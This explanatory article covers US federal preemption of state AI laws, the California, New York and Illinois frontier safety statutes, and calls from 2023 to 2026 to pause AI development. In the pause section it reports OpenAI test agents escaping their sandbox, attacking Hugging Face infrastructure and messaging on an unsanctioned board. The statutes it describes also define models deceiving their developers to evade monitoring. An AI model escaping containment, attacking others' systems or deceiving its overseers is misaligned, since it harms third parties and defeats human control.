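# AI company policy frameworks and US federal preemption of state AI laws

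## Preemption, moratoria and the state laws in dispute

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence, but state legislatures have passed laws on it. Since 2023, AI companies, their investors and the White House have proposed alternatives to detailed regulation: a single light federal rule, voluntary testing of new models, faster construction of data centers, and public spending on society's resilience to harm from AI. In most of these proposals, they also ask Congress for preemption, in which a federal law, or a federal action with the force of law, overrides state law on the same matter. The dispute is over how much state law would be overridden and what, if anything, would replace it.

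Participants have used "moratorium" for two separate demands. A pause on AI development would halt or slow the building of more capable systems, and people worried about the dangers of those systems have called for one since 2023. A freeze on state AI laws would bar states from passing or enforcing AI rules for a set number of years. The preemption fight concerned the freeze, which congressional Republicans tried to enact in 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, traces the fight to Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a decade-long ban that the Senate struck on July 1, 2025. Supporters had by then relabeled the ban a "temporary pause" (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*), which made the two ideas even easier to confuse. It would have restricted state governments without limiting what developers could train.

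### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for Congress, describes the two ways courts apply it, express and implied preemption. In express preemption, the federal statute contains a clause overriding certain state laws, and small differences in wording greatly affect which laws it overrides. Courts read the phrase "related to" broadly, so a clause that uses it can override a state rule with an indirect but significant effect on the federal scheme. The railroad safety statute instead overrides a state rule once a federal regulation is "covering" the same subject, which the Supreme Court has held happens only where the regulation substantially subsumes that subject.

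Courts infer implied preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal law, even if it has no preemption clause. It takes two forms. Under field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules. Nuclear safety is one such field, but preemption there has limits. Bullock notes that courts have held that federal law displaces state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, while many other state laws on the same plants survive. Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way when a company cannot comply with both it and federal law, or when it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

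Judges have sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that federal appeals courts have disagreed since a 2016 decision over whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Vague wording in an AI statute would leave much of the outcome to litigation.

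Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. A ceiling makes the federal rule both the minimum and the maximum. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules on that ground, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. A floor sets only the minimum. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for example, overrides inconsistent state laws but does not treat a state law as inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection.

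Savings clauses and sunsets can also limit a preemption clause. A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that the federal statute leaves standing, but courts may still find some of those laws preempted. The federal auto safety statute has a savings clause for liability under common law (the body of law that judges build up case by case). In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt common-law claims, but it then found the claims in that case impliedly preempted. A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. If a preemption clause has a sunset, states regain their power when the clause expires. Supporters of the 2025 freeze cut its length from ten years to five while looking for votes.

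Unlike most earlier preemption, the freeze came with no federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that Congress has typically set federal rules when it displaced state laws. In food labeling, for example, manufacturers wanted relief from a tangle of state bills, and Congress gave it to them together with tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. The study also cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also has a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. That gives challengers a constitutional argument against any freeze without such a scheme.

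Defenders of preemption reply that deregulation can itself be a federal policy. They have a precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which cut back federal rules on airlines and barred states from stepping in. Bullock accepts the precedent but notes that the act was narrower than the 2025 freeze. It covered airline "rates, routes, or services" and left alone state law on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning, whereas the freeze would have reached nearly every law aimed at AI. He prefers preemption no wider than the federal policy that comes with it, adjusted over years as the technology develops. He grants there is a case for moving early, since premature state rules can lock an industry into a bad path and a polarized Congress may not manage the piecemeal approach of the last century. The strength of that case depends on how burdensome state laws are. In September 2025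 Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not arrived. They thought the case for a federal rule was strongest for the development of large models, which has a national market and high fixed costs, and weakest for uses of AI in fields that states already regulate.

### Frontier developers and compute thresholds

Three states have since passed laws on model development. All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a frontier model, and define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer uses to modify the model. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

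The 10^26 compute threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a rough measure of danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. The European Union addresses this problem by setting its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and by letting its AI Office designate smaller models directly. California's solution is slower. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

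Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies qualify. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and concluded that the California test would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few, because Anthropic, which is not in that count, has published a compliance framework under the California law and describes itself as a frontier developer.

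### The three frontier safety laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three laws, and much of the wording of the other two follows it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

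The laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

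The publication duties are nearly identical on paper. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests against them, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and manages the risks of using its models internally. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize in the report their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

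The laws differ more on deadlines, audits and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
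| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Due to start January 1, 2027; framework duty from January 1, 2028 |

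The signing and starting dates for California come from *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed the January 2027 start as of the site's last check on October 24, 2026.

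The reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which is narrowly defined. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry.

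Only Illinois requires audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, calls it the first state to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are, but the act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, though the developer pays the fee. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

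None of the three state laws requires official approval before a model is released or sets a level of acceptable risk. Mainly, they let the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that hides an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The company writes that framework, and a vague one is harder to break. The fines are also small. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the share shrinks as revenue grows. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

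The laws also differ in ways the table doesn't show. SB 53 and the Illinois act protect employees who report dangers, but the final text of New York's RAISE Act dropped such protections. New York and Illinois require large developers to register with the state and share the cost of administering the law. New York's new office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so the RAISE Act's requirements could expand without another vote of the legislature.

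All three laws allow for a federal standard. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. In Illinois, a company that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, but the standard must include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois also reserves the subject to the state. Legislators in both states thus accepted for their own cities the argument for uniform rules that AI companies make about the states.

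The federal office closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring say that federal legislation is unlikely in the near term and that the three states have therefore effectively created a national compliance standard. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for a strategy of pursuing that outcome, in which states pass matching laws that Congress later adopts.

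### State laws on the use of AI

Most state AI laws do not concern frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins, citing a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Legislators in 22 states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and legislators in 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Other laws create study commissions or fund research, and place no burden on anyone. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes other proposals on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, is the broadest law of this type. AP reported in March 2026 that Texas requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when consumers are dealing with AI, and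 prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

Unlike the frontier statutes, these laws apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening a job applicant or publishing a fake video of a candidate, regardless of how much compute went into the model. The harm is usually to one identifiable person, and the duty often falls on the employer, campaign or clinic that uses the system, though Colorado and Texas also put some duties on developers. A preemption clause limited to model development would therefore strike down SB 53 and similar laws but leave most of the deepfake laws in place. The 2025 freeze would have covered both groups. According to a Senate Commerce Committee analysis, it would have made laws on discrimination, sexual deepfakes and election advertising unenforceable, and would even have stopped states from enforcing policies on their own purchases of AI.

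### Which frontier bills passed

The frontier laws are mild partly because stronger versions failed. CSIS compared six state bills with European rules, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, covering events through June 2026. It found that modest bills, which mirrored what the companies already did, became law, while the most demanding ones gained no traction. The clearest failure was California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, and required a way to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown requirement.

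Bills that passed were also softened. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models and required outside evaluation, but the signed text included neither provision. California senators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was removed before the final vote. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final SB 53 became the benchmark that other states moved toward.

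The sample is small, with six bills, of which only one was vetoed and two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending when CSIS wrote. Illinois is a partial exception because its bill kept the audit requirement that was dropped in California and New York. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so industry opposition to audits is not uniform. Still, the changes to RAISE and SB 53 all went in the same direction, which is better evidence for the finding than the number of bills.

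Anthropic and CSIS differ on how much a law achieves by copying industry practice. Anthropic acknowledges that much of what it published under SB 53 grew out of practices it had followed since 2023. It argues that the law stops companies from quietly dropping such commitments when competition increases, and it wants Congress to make them national. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 assessment by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also points to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model to vetted organizations because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled that decision, and the three state laws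 would not change that.

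## Calls to pause AI development, 2023 to 2026

The state frontier laws give no official the power to stop a training run. Scientists and campaigners were calling for a stop to AI development before any of those laws existed. By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, though most still rejected a full stop.

### The 2023 letter and Altman's licensing plan

The best-known call was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it. They also asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs did not act quickly.

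The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the pause would not cover all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. It also describes the threshold as models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter said "more powerful". A model can be more powerful without being larger, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so a rival lab could not have known for certain whether its own model exceeded the threshold. The compute thresholds that governments adopted later avoid this problem.

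More than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune*. They included Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

No leading lab announced a pause in response. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July and released its first model in November. Several companies did make conditional promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those models outpaced its safeguards, and similar commitments that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. These promises set a trigger instead of a fixed period, and each company decides for itself whether it has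 reached that trigger.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he thought the letter had framed the problem wrongly. Instead of a pause, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. He also wanted safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. Licensing would have stopped only the developers that failed to qualify, but it would still have been much stricter than the state frontier laws that followed.

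### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, less than four months after the Senate rejected the freeze on state AI laws, the Future of Life Institute organized a second appeal. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

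The 2023 pause would have ended after a set time unless labs or governments extended it. The ban in the 2025 statement would last until those who want to build superintelligence had persuaded both scientists and the public. A signatory writing in Asia Times called the new text a global ban rather than a temporary pause. But the 2025 statement targeted a more distant technology. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next round of training runs, whereas a lab could accept the 2025 wording and carry on by maintaining that its current work was not superintelligence. The statement named no body to judge when the conditions had been met and set no technical limit for labs.

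The vaguer target may have helped to broaden support. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatories to the statement, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed both men alongside Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump. In polling that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. A commenter quoted those figures under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, an online forum post. The institute was campaigning on the question it polled, so the figures are better evidence of unease than of support for a particular law.

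### Company leaders endorse a slowdown

By early 2026, some lab leaders had also expressed conditional support for slowing or pausing AI development. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, collects three of their statements. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

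The bill that Sanders was promoting with those quotations used "moratorium" in another sense. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would limit the supply of computing power, but it would not directly bar a company from training a model in a data center it already has.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, the signatories believed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. They did not demand an immediate slowdown.

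Then OpenAI lost control of some of its own agents during a test. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI responded by pausing work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Sanders's office wrote in September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honor its promises to stop. That overlooks OpenAI's pause, although OpenAI acted only after the agents had escaped.

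On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The first of his plan's three escalating steps would place outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside companies and give them the kind of access employees have. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

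Amodei went further on November 30, announcing that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model from November to January. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wanted a legislated slowdown, in which the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

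The delay is a modest setback. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not take it as bad news.

### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Legally, a slowdown that depends on rivals also slowing down looks much like an agreement among competitors to offer customers less. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated between the labs "or at least" enabled their talks, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) also reports that Altman, in reply,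 welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements that restrain trade, and seek triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint rests entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's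 decision to go ahead as a sign of intent.

The Supreme Court has already rejected one defense the companies might raise. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The plaintiffs' weak point is proving an agreement, since executives can praise the same essay on the same day without committing to slow any product. The most damaging evidence may be OpenAI policy chief Chris Lehane's confirmation that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but companies can work together without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

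Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. Holland & Knight now advises that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". A narrow waiver that let labs share the results of safety tests would carry less risk for customers than a broader one that let them agree on release dates.

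### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

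In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than usual. They include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that one could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that matches humans artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it. The ban also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

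The bill goes further by prohibiting any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six traits include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The list gives regulators something to test for, which the 2025 statement did not, but it also covers existing products. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw the leading labs' current models, whereas the 2023 signatories had left products already on the market alone.

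METR's findings make that objection harder to dismiss. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Schlangen notes that the original bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need to define it.

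Several current AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the September bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP story in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

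### China, verification and unequal compliance

The main argument for a pause is that AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. Automated research widens the gap, because each generation of models helps produce the next one sooner. More time would let safety work catch up, but a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Supporters therefore want all companies to pause together, either voluntarily or because government requires it.

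The most common objection to a pause is that China would not stop. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-month pause confined to the United States could use up half the lead or all of it. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The lead is worth protecting if the main threat is a hostile government with better AI, but it offers little protection if the main threat is that developers cannot control what they build. Amodei fears both, which is why he wants to slow down without stopping.

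Sanders responds by calling for a treaty, citing the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not any were reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

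A treaty also needs verification, which remains the least developed part of the case for a pause. Large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide, but smaller experiments that improve a model's methods leave far less evidence. Anthropic's delay illustrates the difficulty, since research continued while the main training run was on hold. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them. These recommendations imply that the tools are not ready.

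Compliance could be just as uneven inside the United States. One leading company has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to an article in Lawfare. If every lab attaches that condition, they can all support a pause without any of them starting one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, set out four ways around the problem. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or obey a law requiring them to run tests and stop when they find dangerous capabilities. Only a legal duty binds a company that does not want to join. It also reduces the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a statute instead of a private agreement. Amodei also wrote in November that the only way to ensure widespread compliance was to "enshrine it in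 law".

### Did pause calls give way to national frameworks?

Altman moved from supporting licensing in 2023 toward a lighter federal rule, and OpenAI's requests to Washington came to center on uniform national standards. These changes fit a common account in which the pause movement faded after 2023 and national frameworks took its place. But Altman had not called for the 2023 pause, so his change of position is not evidence that its supporters gave up.

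The Future of Life Institute first called for a six-month pause and later for an open-ended prohibition. Musk signed the pause letter, built a competing lab, and by 2026 was again endorsing a slowdown. Amodei moved from a conditional company policy to asking for legal limits on the whole industry, but still rejected a general pause. Sanders and Casar took up the cause in Congress after the frameworks had appeared. Trump's position did not change. In his speech to the United Nations, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

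Calls for a slowdown and calls for a federal framework now overlap, sometimes within one company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for binding federal duties on frontier developers and "surgical" preemption of state laws on the same safety functions, while the company's chief executive campaigns for a slower pace. OpenAI also wants a federal framework, and holds that democratic processes, not any one lab, should decide the pace of AI. Whether a national framework could slow development depends on its powers. A statute that only required disclosure would leave companies in control of the pace, even if it displaced every state law on the subject.

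## What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and wanted the new plan by July. The White House (2025) later published over 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Google both submitted theirs on March 13, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also contributed. All three wanted federal law to replace state rules on frontier models. They also asked the government to test models, speed up construction and defend American companies' interests abroad, while placing very few binding duties on developers.

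### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI (2025) put preemption first in its submission and offered a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department in return. The department would run it, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and companies of any size could join. Those that joined would have a single "front door" to the federal government, and agencies would learn about the risks and capabilities of their models, partly through testing on secure federal premises. The department would also coordinate standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models.

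In return, members would receive classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. The Commerce Department could therefore have set up the testing by itself, but it could not have delivered preemption, the main benefit.

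Insurance Journal (2025) summed up OpenAI's proposal as relief from state rules, "if and when enacted", in exchange for voluntary access to models. The qualification matters because no state had a frontier safety law in March 2025, and Newsom had already vetoed OpenAI's one example, SB 1047. OpenAI also cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, but states had passed only 107 AI laws in 2024, so most of the 781 were unlikely to take effect. The submission begins by offering companies relief from all 781 bills, but the specific benefit covers only rules on frontier model security, so it is unclear whether the proposal would preempt a bill on discrimination in hiring.

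OpenAI would have limited preemption to companies that joined its proposed federal testing partnership. The advantage over a blanket override is that companies would have a reason to join, since those that refused testing would stay under state law. This incentive works only while states have laws that companies want to avoid. OpenAI did not propose letting the government delay a release or order a fix if testing found a danger, and it did not explain whether a company that left the partnership would lose its protection from state law. The partnership was far less strict than the licensing agency that Altman had proposed in 2023.

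OpenAI's main argument was that state laws handicap American companies against Chinese ones, because they are easier to enforce against American companies. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had recently come close to American models, as evidence that the US lead was narrow. The argument has some force, but it supports lighter rules in general, since a federal duty that cost American companies the same amount would handicap them just as much. The case for federal rules in particular depends on the cost of complying with many different state laws, and OpenAI offered little evidence of that cost beyond the number of bills.

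### The fight over SB 1047

The vetoed bill was much stricter than the state laws that followed. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it would initially have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 1047*, the text that legislators passed, would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In that case, the developer could have used the model only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

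Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of the bill and describes Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) endorsed the goal of safe development but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. It wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that states would weaken the whole effort by competing with them for the few available specialists. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. It accepted that states could still pass laws on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI, Google and a16z all relied on some version of this division in 2025, with the federal government responsible for models and states responsible for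 at least some uses.

Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) doubted the size threshold and objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. This is close to the companies' view that rules should depend on how AI is used. But he also wanted mandatory safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and he refused to wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes that later bill as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". The veto did not settle whether states could regulate frontier models, and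 six months later OpenAI raised that question with the federal government.

### Copyright, exports and infrastructure

OpenAI's other requests would have expanded the government's role. On copyright, it did not ask for a new statute, but it wanted officials to defend fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without a license, as a basis for training AI. It also wanted the government to monitor lawsuits and policy debates and intervene where necessary, discourage other countries from applying stricter copyright rules to American companies, and open more government data to developers. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from works instead of reproducing them, and that Chinese developers would use copyrighted material regardless of the law. Without fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". If true, that would show that the data is valuable,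 but it would not explain why authors should supply it without payment.

On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the structure of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. It proposed moving more countries into the top tier, removing limits on how much computing power each could buy and coordinating bans on Chinese equipment such as Huawei's chips. Google objected to the rule more strongly, arguing that it placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, of which Google is one.

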